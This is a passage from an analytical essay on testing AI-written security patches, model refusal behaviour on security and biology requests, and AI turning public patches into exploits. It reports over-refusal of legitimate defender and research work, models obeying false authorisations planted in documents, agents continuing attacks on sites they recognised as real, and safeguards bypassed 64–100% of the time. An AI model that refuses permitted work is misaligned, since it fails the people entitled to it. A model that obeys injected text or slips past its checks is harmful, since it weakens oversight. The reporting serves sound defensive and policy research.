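| Zhang and colleagues | A minimal patching agent | 46% (26 of 57) |
| Team Atlanta | Best of ten set-ups, early 2026 | About 20% |
| Team Atlanta | Weakest of the ten | About 40% |
| *CodeMechanic* | The paper's own system | 33% (17 of 51) |

The reviewers didn't all define "wrong" the same way. The *CodeMechanic* figure counts only patches that broke something the program was supposed to do. Only 17 of the 51 patches did everything the developers' repair did.

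Testing the patches with more attacks would not have caught all of these errors. Team Atlanta sorted its 145 wrong patches by cause, sometimes giving one patch several causes. The most common cause, with 55 entries, was a change to the program's normal behaviour. A typical patch added a correct check and then skipped work that the program still needed to do. An ordinary test of that work would reveal the mistake and would be safe to publish. Another 38 entries were for suppressing the symptom without fixing the bug, and 28 were for adding a check that was too weak. Variants of the attack are most useful for catching the last two kinds of error.

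The competition's more accurate systems got 16–21% of their patches wrong, a lower share than the two general agents. Zhang and colleagues found that these systems tested patches against several triggers, fuzzed the patched program, or asked a model to criticise the patch. That fits the calculation, but the systems differed in many other ways, so we can't tell how much the extra tests contributed.

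### Attacking the patched program again

*P2Patch* comes closer to a controlled comparison. It used 101 known vulnerabilities from 61 projects in C, C++ and Java. One AI agent wrote an input that triggered the flaw, and a second changed the program until the input no longer triggered it. The first agent then attacked the patched program. If the attack succeeded, the second agent had to strengthen the patch, for up to four rounds.

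In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had blocked the original trigger. Both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but the share was between 31% and 47% across Haiku and three models from other companies. Some of these successes may be essentially the original attack, because the researchers confirmed that each one worked but had no automated check that it took a different route.

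The researchers used a separate set of human-written attacks, which neither agent had seen, to compare the full method with two simpler ones. Each figure in the table is the average share of attacks that the final patches blocked.

| Evidence during the repair | Attacks that the official fix blocks | Attacks that get past the official fix |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the flaw, with no trigger | 78.1% | 42.1% |
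| One trigger | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| One trigger, then repeated attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

The gain from the single trigger was too small to distinguish from chance, but the further gain from repeated attacks was large enough. In one case the trigger seems to have hurt. The agent given the trigger repaired only the route that the trigger used, while the agent without it repaired more.

This result only partly supports Katie Moussouris's case for letting models write tests. It supports repeating the loop of repair and attack, as she describes defenders doing, but gives little reason to think that one reproduction test makes a model's patches much better. There are still two reasons not to dismiss the single test. First, the researchers lowered the one-trigger figures by giving a zero to any run that ended without an accepted patch, including two in which the agent never produced a working trigger.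 Second, the experiment measured whether a trigger improves patches, and a test that barely improves them can still catch a bad patch before anyone installs it.

The full method cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single repair from the description alone. That difference is trivial for a serious vulnerability. Deciding what to do with the attacks is harder, because those in the right-hand column worked even on programs with the official fix. Projects have since closed 14 of these gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. Until a gap was closed, an attacker with the test could have used it against people who had installed the official fix.

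The researchers also ran LoopRepair, an existing repair system that accepts a patch after replaying one crashing input. It accepted patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. The researchers then tried their separate attacks on the 39 vulnerabilities they could score, and LoopRepair's patches blocked every attack on only ten.

A repair system can tailor its patch to any test it has seen, so a test it hasn't seen is better evidence. Wu and colleagues describe earlier research in which novice programmers also fitted their patches too closely to the available tests. Whoever writes the variants should therefore withhold some from the person or model writing the patch.

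### The FLAWED study

The vulnerabilities in these experiments were often old or simple. In May 2026 a security team at 1Password, which makes a password manager, began testing frontier models on difficult new ones. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports the results. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects".

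The team chose six serious vulnerabilities, including ones in Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. Each had an official fix that changed several files, functions or routes through the code. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team wanted vulnerabilities less than two months old so that the fixes wouldn't be in the models' training data.

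The models were ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the looser safeguards their makers give vetted security users. Depending on the mode, they wrote the patch in one go, revised it using an automatic validator, or explored the problem freely. The team could also supply a script that reproduced the flaw, so that a model could check its own work. Some instructions deliberately gave the wrong cause or suggested the wrong repair.

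1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for 6,080 patches, after the team excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix:

- 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly.
- 20.1% fixed it but changed some unrelated behaviour.
- 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or did both.

When the models had only correct guidance, 31% of the patches were clean fixes, compared with 15% when they had wrong guidance. These figures average the three modes, so they don't show how much the validator helped.

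The study also found patches that passed a test but missed the root cause. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs, users' text could reach a component that ran it as code. A proper repair replaces that component with a restricted one, but both models often left it in place and neutralised certain characters in the text instead. Such a patch may stop the malicious text in the proof of concept but let other malicious text through. More than a third of the patches that fixed their flaw had a weakness of this sort, and by 1Password's count, 17% of all patches were robust fixes.

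The percentages are less exact than they look because the two models graded the patches, including their own. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, notes the paper's finding that these grades matched human reviewers' only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, the graders compared patches with an official fix that contained a bug. According to the post, 248 patches repeated the bug, and the graders caught 24 of them. Errors like these would make the models look better than they were.

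Other features of the study could have made the models look worse. In October, 1Password acknowledged feedback that its constraints, including cost limits and default settings, may have held the models back. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* points out that the team didn't test newer models such as Mythos. The six repairs were also deliberately complicated, so the results are little evidence of how well the models would add a missing check that takes one line.

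In response to 1Password, Anthropic said that patch verification should be "execution-grounded rather than inspection-based", meaning that people should run the patched program instead of only reading the patch. It also said that experts should be the final reviewers. Moussouris argues much the same, but adds that Anthropic's safeguards get in the way.

### A vendor's test of Fable 5

Functional tests are a poor replacement for security tests. Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks based on real vulnerabilities just after the model's release in June. The model's code passed the functional tests on 59.8% of the tasks and the security tests on 19.0% (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*). So on at least 40% of the tasks, the code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests.

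Endor has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code needs checking, and its benchmark results depend on more than skill at repair. Fifteen runs exceeded a 40-minute limit, and in 33 others Endor concluded that the model had reproduced a fix from its training data. The model refused none of the 200 tasks, but these were requests for repairs rather than attacks.

In one of Fable 5's best results, the patch passed even the security tests but left part of the problem unfixed. The task was to stop small compressed messages from expanding until they overwhelmed a program. Fable 5 limited the size of the compressed message, as the project's developers had. The developers later had to limit the expanded size too, because a message under the first limit could still grow enormously.

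### When a failed test misleads

The calculation assumed that a correct patch always passes, but correct patches sometimes fail. giovannigatti (2026) tested five models on 20 real vulnerabilities and later found that five of the security tests rejected valid repairs. Correcting those tests raised each model's score by three to seven percentage points.

An attack that still works after a patch can also be misleading. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes PAGENT, an AI agent that writes inputs that crash programs. The researchers tested it on 203 known vulnerabilities in ten C and C++ projects and found 32 that its inputs could still trigger in the patched code.

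The researchers suggest that in each of these 32 cases, the patch may have been incomplete or the input may have found a different flaw. The second explanation is plausible because PAGENT's feedback steered it toward reaching more of the program, including parts unrelated to the target flaw. Somebody has to trace each crash to its cause to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the developers have a flaw to fix in their current code, and the input that revealed it needs the same care as one that triggers any other unpatched vulnerability.

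### When a crash is enough

For a memory bug, a test that only causes a crash is usually as good a check on the patch as a working exploit. The exploit starts by triggering the same bug, so a patch that blocks the trigger also stops the exploit. A failed exploit can even be weaker evidence than a crash that no longer happens, because a wrong patch might accidentally rearrange the program's memory just enough to break the exploit's later steps while the bug remains. In the calculation, replacing the crashing input with a finished exploit would leave the 40% unchanged or raise it.

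Testing a patch against more crashing inputs would lower the risk that a bad fix passes, and developers can find those inputs by fuzzing from the original trigger. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes this as a stronger check than replaying one input, though a patch can pass both and still leave another way to trigger the bug. It also describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for the current backlog of vulnerabilities. Review catches some problems that a crash test can't. Team Atlanta found patches that stopped a crash by giving the program more memory but left it silently reading garbage.

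A more complete attack adds information when the flaw doesn't cause a crash. Examples in *P2Patch* include missing permission checks and injection, in which a program treats a user's text as a command. A test for such a flaw can use a dummy file or account so that nothing private leaks, but it still shows how to carry out the attack. For one kind of Java flaw, Team Atlanta describes a tool that raises an alarm when an input makes the program load a class with a particular name. The test needs no harmful code, although an attacker who obtained it could try to make the program load something else.

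An exploit is also necessary when developers leave a bug in place and try to contain the damage, for example by running the program in a sandbox, which restricts what it can reach. The program will still crash, so a crash test can't show whether the containment works. To find out, someone has to take control of the program and try to get out of the sandbox.

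## Whether a model can tell verification from attack

Testing a sandbox and breaking out of one may require the same code. A model asked for that code usually has only the request and any attached files to go on, and people who disagree about patch tests also disagree about whether that is enough information to decide. Recent experiments suggest that models often misjudge the information they have, and that the deciding fact is sometimes missing.

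### Refusals at a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender at a sanctioned event, so it counted every refusal as a mistake. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and the open-weight Llama 3.3 (6.6%).

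The models refused 43.8% of requests about securing systems against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs. They also refused more often when a request contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", or when it included a sign that the work was authorised, such as a mention of the competition.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
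| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8% |
| With attack vocabulary but no sign of authorisation | 28.7% |
| With both | 50.0% |

The last figure is shaky because the other percentages imply that only about ten requests had both features. The evidence that mentioning authorisation backfired is better. When the researchers rewrote requests to remove the mention, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they rewrote only requests that a model had already refused, some of that fall could be due to chance, since a model may answer on a second try anyway.

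A model has good reason to give little weight to a claim that anyone can make. It should treat the claim as a warning sign only if attackers make it more often than defenders do. The competition data can't show whether they do, because all the users were defenders.

The true refusal rates were probably lower than reported. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, this method flagged 50% as refusals, while human reviewers flagged 35%. One of the phrases was a warning that something was "potentially dangerous", so a helpful answer with that warning could count as a refusal. Answers to requests with attack vocabulary probably contain more of these warnings, which may have exaggerated the effect of wording.

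Single words don't explain most of the refusals. The researchers trained a classifier to predict refusals from the overall meaning of each request, and it scored 0.83, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only attack words and signs of authorisation scored 0.57. The models seem to have refused requests that broadly resembled harmful ones, as requests for patch tests often do.

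Some newer models also refuse too much. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that in its cyber coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. Anthropic has since loosened Fable's safeguards.

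### Looking beyond the request

An agent can sometimes find information that a request leaves out. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent asked to attack a website should examine the site before deciding whether to refuse. The framework would always allow attacks on practice sites and always refuse attacks on government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems. For everything else, including most security work, the decision would depend on the context.

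The researchers gave eight models 20 tasks, with five attempts at each. In one version, the target was a harmless dummy site under a real site's web address. Three models refused every time, and three others refused at least 70% of the time. In another version, the models saw a real website from one of the four forbidden areas, with vulnerable pages that the researchers had added on their own machine. Six of the eight models refused this version no more than 5% of the time.

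The model examined the site and then refused, as the researchers wanted, in only 18 of the 800 attempts on real sites. This count excludes refusals made without examining the site. GPT-5.2, the most cautious model, refused 62% of the time, but it had recognised that the site was real before only 13 of those refusals. The other models' failure is harder to excuse, because most usually recognised the site as real when shown what they had seen at the start of a task, yet they had gone on with the attack.

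Better observation would solve only part of the problem, because an agent can learn that a site belongs to a hospital but usually can't tell whether the hospital hired the user to test it. Jones and colleagues accept that "AI agents cannot reliably verify legitimate authorization".

The system that runs the model could verify authorisation and pass the result on. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use such information in office tasks, such as emailing a list of clients. It used 135 pairs of identical requests, and a model passed a pair only if it carried out the authorised request and refused the unauthorised one. When the system gave no information about authorisation, ten models passed 5.8% of the pairs, which they could do only by chance because they saw the same text both times. When the system supplied the information, they passed 49%.

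Nearly all of the improvement came from refusing unauthorised requests. The models still failed to complete about 37% of authorised requests, sometimes because the files looked sensitive and sometimes for technical reasons, such as running out of turns. A vetted maintainer could have the same trouble with a patch test, which may look dangerous regardless of her credentials.

The information also has to reach the model through a channel that users and outsiders can't write to. Siu and colleagues put false authorisations into documents, and models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. They conclude that the software around the model should enforce permissions. That software can block forbidden actions but can't make a model carry out permitted ones.

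### Five dimensions of a request

Another approach is to ignore what users say about themselves and judge the work they ask for. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, give an example in which three leading models refused a request and then complied when only the introduction changed. Most of these researchers work at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. With other security experts, they developed five dimensions for rating a request:

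- **Offensive action contribution** is how much of an attack the answer would complete. Searching code for flaws contributes a little, and writing an exploit contributes much more. An agent that also finds targets and attacks them does nearly all the work.
- **Offensive risk** is the harm that could follow if the user were hostile, including how far it could spread and how hard it would be to reverse.
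- **Technical complexity** is the level of expertise in the answer, from none to more than ten years' experience.
- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve the security of the user or their organisation.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often honest users would send such a request.

A company can combine the ratings to suit its tolerance for risk. One strict rule that Linder and colleagues describe allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit.

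The dimensions correspond roughly to the quantities in the earlier calculation about blocking, in which *p* was the share of attackers, *H* the harm from answering one and *C* the loss from blocking a defender. A company can use contribution, risk and complexity to help estimate *H*, and defensive benefit to help estimate *C*. To estimate *p*, it also needs to know how often attackers send the request, which the researchers suggest as a possible sixth dimension.

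So far the ratings depend on experts, who sometimes disagree, and the researchers haven't measured whether a policy based on the ratings makes fewer mistakes. An attacker can also split an attack into requests that each look harmless. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the framework, therefore calls rating individual requests "necessary, but not sufficient".

### Three requests for a patch test

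Suppose a model receives three requests, each about a memory bug in widely used software. One user wants a regression test for an old, public bug in their own code. Another wants a test for a fix that the project has merged but not yet shipped to users. A third wants a finished exploit "to confirm the patch" in someone else's product. Linder and colleagues don't rate patch tests, so the ratings below are only an illustration.

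| Dimension | Old public bug | Unshipped fix | Finished exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Offensive risk | Low | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Technical complexity | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Defensive benefit | Moderate | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | High | Moderate | Low |

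The model can decide the request about the old bug from its content alone. It can read the code and the repair, and public records show when the bug became known. A test that stops at a crash adds little to those records, and most users have had time to update. A stranger would therefore gain little from the test, so it hardly matters whether the code belongs to the user, and the request passes even the strict rule.

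The test for the unshipped fix could be identical, but the software's users don't have the fix yet. None of the five dimensions deals directly with timing, although a higher offensive risk can reflect it. Irregular's 2024 article *Navigating Dual-Use* does consider timing, and suggests that a company might refuse to write exploits for newly published flaws but allow them for older ones that most systems should have patched.

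If the project is open source, an attacker can read the merged fix and send the model exactly what the maintainer would send. Writing a crash test is still defensible, because the fix already shows where the bug is. The model can also advise the maintainer to keep the test private until the fix is released, as Mozilla does with its sensitive tests.

If the unshipped fix were for a missing permission check, the test would be nearly the same as the attack, so a model couldn't tell the maintainer from an attacker by the content of the request. Authorisation could distinguish them if, for example, the project's hosting service confirmed to the AI company that the user has the right to approve changes.

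A user who wants a finished exploit is asking for more than the stated purpose requires. A crash test would confirm that a memory bug is fixed at least as well, so the model can offer one without deciding whether the user is honest. If the user insists on the exploit, the model still can't conclude that they're an attacker, because they may need it to test a company's sandbox. But nothing in the request can prove that the user works for the company or that the company has agreed to the test.

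### What a model can do besides refuse

Irregular lists several responses between allowing and refusing a request, such as monitoring the user or requiring verification. With a patch test, the model can also change what it produces.

Answering in full burdens honest users the least, since they get a test they can read, run again and keep in the project. An attacker gets the same test, and the company can't take it back. That does little harm if the test checks for the old bug, but a lot if it is a finished exploit.

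The model can instead write the least dangerous test that still distinguishes the fixed version from the unfixed one. The test might stop at a crash, or open a dummy file instead of a private one. A weaker test shows the user less about how much damage the flaw could do, and a capable attacker may still be able to build on it. The model should run the test on both versions to check that it distinguishes them, and tell the user what it left out, since the user may otherwise think the test proves more than it does.

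A company could also let the model write the full attack, run it in isolation and return only the result. Linder and colleagues note that some companies may want models to help write code but not to carry out actions. For a patch test, it may be safer to let the model run the code but not share it, because a user who never receives the exploit can't use it. However, the company has to keep the attack contained, and the user gets no test to warn her if the bug comes back.

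When a fix can only be tested with an attack, and honest users need that test, the natural response is to verify users. Verification takes honest users' time, reduces their privacy, and excludes some of them. The *SudoBench* results suggest that models may also refuse some verified users unless the company trains the models to act on the authorisation.

If the model declines, it can still suggest other ways to confirm the fix. A customer who wants to check a vendor's patch could look at the version number, ask the vendor for its test results or hire a tester who has permission. These options are slower than running the attack or provide weaker evidence, but they give the customer a next step. Suggesting them puts almost no burden on the company and reveals very little to an attacker.

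Monitoring can accompany any of these responses and may catch someone who spreads an attack over many requests. But the company then has to keep records of those requests, which may describe unfixed bugs.

### Biology and chemistry

When a biologist asks for a positive control, a model can give only information, and someone with a laboratory has to do the rest. This often makes a safe answer easier to give than in software. For a virus test, the model can recommend a non-infectious control from an established supplier and say which steps of the test it covers, without explaining how to grow the virus. If the work requires a live pathogen, as some drug research does, whether to help depends only on whether the work is authorised. The United States already registers laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms, so an AI company would have official records to check.

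A model usually can't run a biological test in isolation and return the result, but automated laboratories may change that. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) mentions one in which GPT-5 directed experiments to make protein production cheaper. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, while people only prepared reagents and handled supplies. A similar laboratory could in principle test a sample and report only the result. Working with a live pathogen would be much harder, because the laboratory would need physical containment and people to maintain it.

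Models also struggle to recognise legitimate work in biology. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models protein-design tasks in groups of three. The tasks in each group differed only in the target, which was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table compares four models on the least and most dangerous targets.

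| Model | Refused, human protein | Refused, most controlled | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model but distinguished little between the targets. Opus 4.7 refused far more than Opus 4.6, and all of the increase was on the less dangerous targets. A large difference in refusals between targets doesn't prove good judgement, because the tasks with the most controlled targets also had legitimate research purposes. Nine of 18 models tended to answer those tasks partly, with caveats, and a count of refusals can't show whether they left out the dangerous part.

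*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice hazards that the wording of a request conceals. It compared 61 tasks adapted from published research with 46 invented tasks whose danger became clear only after analysis of the attached data. Nearly all of the 16 combinations of model and agent software refused the tasks adapted from research more often than the ones with concealed hazards.

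Most of the refusals came from the AI companies' filters, which blocked requests before the model could reason about them. For GPT-5.5, filters blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. When models could examine the data, they sometimes found the hazard, but too few requests reached them to show how reliably they do so. A model judging a patch test might likewise do better if it could read and run the code before a filter blocked the request because of its wording.

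*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) classifies 542 biology questions in a way that takes the user's authorisation into account. Under its scheme, models should refuse the most dangerous questions from general users, answer a middle group only for vetted researchers and always answer the rest. The middle group includes questions about detailed methods for measuring how much of a pathogen a sample contains. A laboratory might need these methods to prepare a live control.

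The researchers tested how 52 models treat general users, who should get answers only to the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at refusing questions in the other two groups, at 96.4%, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its mistakes were mostly on harmless questions about risky subjects. A laboratory also can't count on a model to treat it consistently. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, some weeks after the first test, and found that the refusal rate for dangerous questions had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points in three of them.

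These benchmarks don't cover the safety tests that chemists run on reactions, where the safe answer is often clearer. A model can recommend a small-scale test for a runaway reaction and help interpret the results, or suggest a harmless simulant for checking a detector. A few government laboratories need the real chemical, but a model can't confirm from a message that one of them sent it.

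## Whether withholding the artifact still slows attackers

Even a model that judged every request correctly would protect few people if attackers could easily get the same code elsewhere. People who disagree about patch tests therefore also disagree about how much withholding a proof-of-concept exploit slows attackers. Attackers used to need weeks to work out an attack from a patch, but AI models can now sometimes do it in hours.

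### Early studies of disclosure and attacks

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks on them. When a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. Patches, or the announcements that came with them, seem to have helped attackers long before AI models could read patches.

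Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million Windows computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000. These figures can't isolate the effect of exploit code, because a disclosure usually includes a description and often a patch as well.

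In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci compared vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited with similar ones that had no recorded attacks, a design medical researchers had used to link smoking to lung cancer. A public proof-of-concept exploit was a much better indicator of attacks than a high severity score, and an exploit for sale on criminal markets was better still.

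A public PoC can predict attacks without causing them. A bug in widely used software attracts both researchers who want recognition and attackers who want victims, so the attacks might have come without the PoC. Sometimes researchers write a PoC because attackers are already using the bug. Security companies also use public PoCs to write the rules that detect attacks, so they may notice more attacks on bugs that have one. Comparing similar vulnerabilities only partly accounts for a bug's appeal to both researchers and attackers, because no database records everything that makes a bug attractive.

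More direct evidence shows that attackers reuse public code when they can. Al Alsadi and colleagues cite research in which criminals attacking internet-connected devices quickly adopted public exploits, and a report of exploitation 22 minutes after disclosure. They also cite Allodi's finding that attackers prefer cheap, high-impact vulnerabilities and take up new exploits selectively. Free code should matter to cost-conscious attackers, but only for bugs they consider worth attacking.

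### React2Shell

React2Shell is a critical flaw in React Server Components, a widely used toolkit for building websites. In December 2025, attackers used a public proof of concept for the flaw to target more than 50 organisations within hours, according to SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. Amazon's threat-intelligence team reported at the time that groups linked to China were among the first to try exploiting it, and that much of the public code attackers were using didn't work.

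Attackers evidently tried ready-made code first, even when it was bad. But the patch was public too, and some of these groups could probably have written their own exploit, so the incident doesn't show how many attacks a delay would have prevented.

In the SC Media column, Douglas McKee nevertheless argues for publishing PoCs. He is a director at Rapid7, a security company that has an interest in the question because it maintains a well-known collection of ready-made exploits. McKee argues that skilled attackers will write an exploit for any bug worth attacking, whether or not researchers publish one. If researchers keep their code private, he says, defenders can't test whether they would detect the attack. He adds that with a PoC, a security company can use AI to write detection rules within seconds.

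McKee also accepts that public code lets unskilled people run attacks they don't understand, which "undeniably increases the likelihood" that someone will exploit a bug. So both sides agree that withholding code stops some attackers, but dispute how many it stops and how much damage those attackers would do.

### What a patch gives away

A patch shows which parts of a program the developers changed. Working out why they changed them often reveals the bug, but this used to take considerable skill and time. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, note that the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft's 2017 patch. In a 2020 analysis of 25 vulnerabilities, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

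Xiao and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measured how much faster the company's models could do this work. They gave six models 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, with Anthropic's safeguards turned off and no internet access. The results from three of the models show the range.

| Model | Patches turned into a crash | Patches turned into a working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
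| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |

The researchers had removed the developers' regression tests from the patches, so the experiment gives a rough idea of what developers gain by keeping such tests private. They gain very little against Mythos Preview, which produced 13 of its 14 crashes within 40 minutes, so a public test would have saved it less than 40 minutes on each of those 13. Withholding the tests would do more against a model like Opus 4.5, which could rarely produce a crash from the patch alone. Mythos Preview also failed on four patches, where a public test might have helped an attacker. Xiao and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with the tests left in, so nobody has measured the difference.

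The exploits took Mythos Preview longer. The first took just under an hour and the eighth about 12 hours. They also worked only against the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser's protection.

Keeping the source code secret didn't stop models from turning patches into attacks either. Xiao and colleagues gave the models 21 Windows patches in compiled form, and Mythos Preview crashed the unpatched system with 18 of the bugs and took full control of it with eight. The crashes cost about $120 each and the exploits about $2,000 each. But at the time, only organisations Anthropic had selected could use Mythos Preview.

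### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

By October anyone could download a model capable of similar work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet shipped to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry et al., 2026) reports that the model produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could have stolen files or saved passwords from anyone who opened a malicious web page in one of these versions, even if they didn't click on anything.

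Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12.

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, and GLM 5.3 had to work out which changes were security fixes. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla also restricts access to its reports on fixed security bugs until most users have updated. These precautions didn't stop the model, though they may have slowed it.

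The $1,000 figure leaves out most of what the research cost. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of what an attacker would face. A criminal starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that preparation or copy it from someone else.

The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second vulnerability that nobody had published. So a published fix wasn't always enough to build an attack, although the model could find the second vulnerability itself. Mozilla fixed that vulnerability on 27 October after Epoch reported it, which should make attacks of this sort harder for a while. Epoch spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks on Chrome, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger model might change that.

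Epoch's researchers told the model only that the work was a security exercise, which an attacker could also claim, and no provider's safeguards interrupted them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They were writing for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but Epoch's experience suggests that attackers may not even need these techniques.

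Some real attacks have come just as quickly. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes a researcher whose team saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public and then use it against government customers. Digital Today reports attacks on two other programs about 10 and 20 hours after disclosure. Speed alone doesn't show whether these attackers used AI or had someone else's code to copy.

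### Reproducing known bugs automatically

The Firefox experiments cover one browser, but other researchers have tested how often AI agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities in web software and in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

| Study | Vulnerabilities | Starting point | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* | 80 in web applications | A written report | 22.5% |
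| Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC* | 100 in the Linux kernel | The patch | 56% |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* | 387 in JavaScript packages | A written description | 82.9% |
| The same 2026 framework | 230 in Go, JavaScript and Python projects | A written description | 54.3% |

The studies used different bugs, so the rise from 22.5% to more than 80% isn't a clean measure of progress. In the 2025 study, the best agent reproduced 63% of flaws in simple JavaScript libraries within three attempts, but no flaws that involved a database. It often couldn't set up the software or log in to it, and the researchers didn't let it use a browser. A successful reproduction cost about $2. The 2026 framework did best on JavaScript packages, which are also easy to set up.

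Pu and colleagues tested their agent only on bugs that human experts had already exploited for rewards from Google. Each attempt cost about $4 and took 19 minutes on average. Retrying the failures raised the success rate from 56% to 64%, and further attempts added nothing. The agent did much worse on bugs that depend on the exact timing of events, reproducing only 29% of them in one run. It did almost as well on bugs patched after its model's training data ended as on earlier ones, so it probably wasn't just remembering published exploits.

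This study counted any kernel crash as a success, but a crash is much less than a working exploit. EconoTimes gives more recent exploit figures in *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). OpenAI said in November that its model, which it built for security work, had reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and developed 948 exploits that gave an ordinary user greater control of the machine. These are totals, not success rates.

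Pu and colleagues also looked at the notes developers write to accompany a patch. The agent reproduced six of the eight bugs whose notes explained how to trigger them, 56% of those whose notes only mentioned that a problem existed, and six of the 13 whose notes didn't mention one. The groups are small, and bugs with fuller notes may have been easier to reproduce. Still, kernel developers who remove the details from these notes, as Willy Tarreau does, can't count on that to hide most bugs from a capable model.

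Anyday Security, which has a commercial interest in the subject, reports in *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) that it gave GLM-5.3 the public advisories and patches for hundreds of bugs in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. The model produced at least a reproducible crash for more than 200 of them, at a median cost of $25.42. It built working exploits for some of the bugs, and Anyday found no public exploit for 80% of those.

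Anyday doesn't give the exact number of bugs it tried or say how many of the 200 went beyond a crash, so its figures don't give a success rate for exploits. The mixture of crashes and exploits may also explain why its median is so far below Epoch's $1,000. Anyday offers the finished code to verified defenders and publishes a free list of which bugs AI can exploit. Attackers can also read the list, which may help them choose which patches to work on.

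### Two ways to read the cheap exploits

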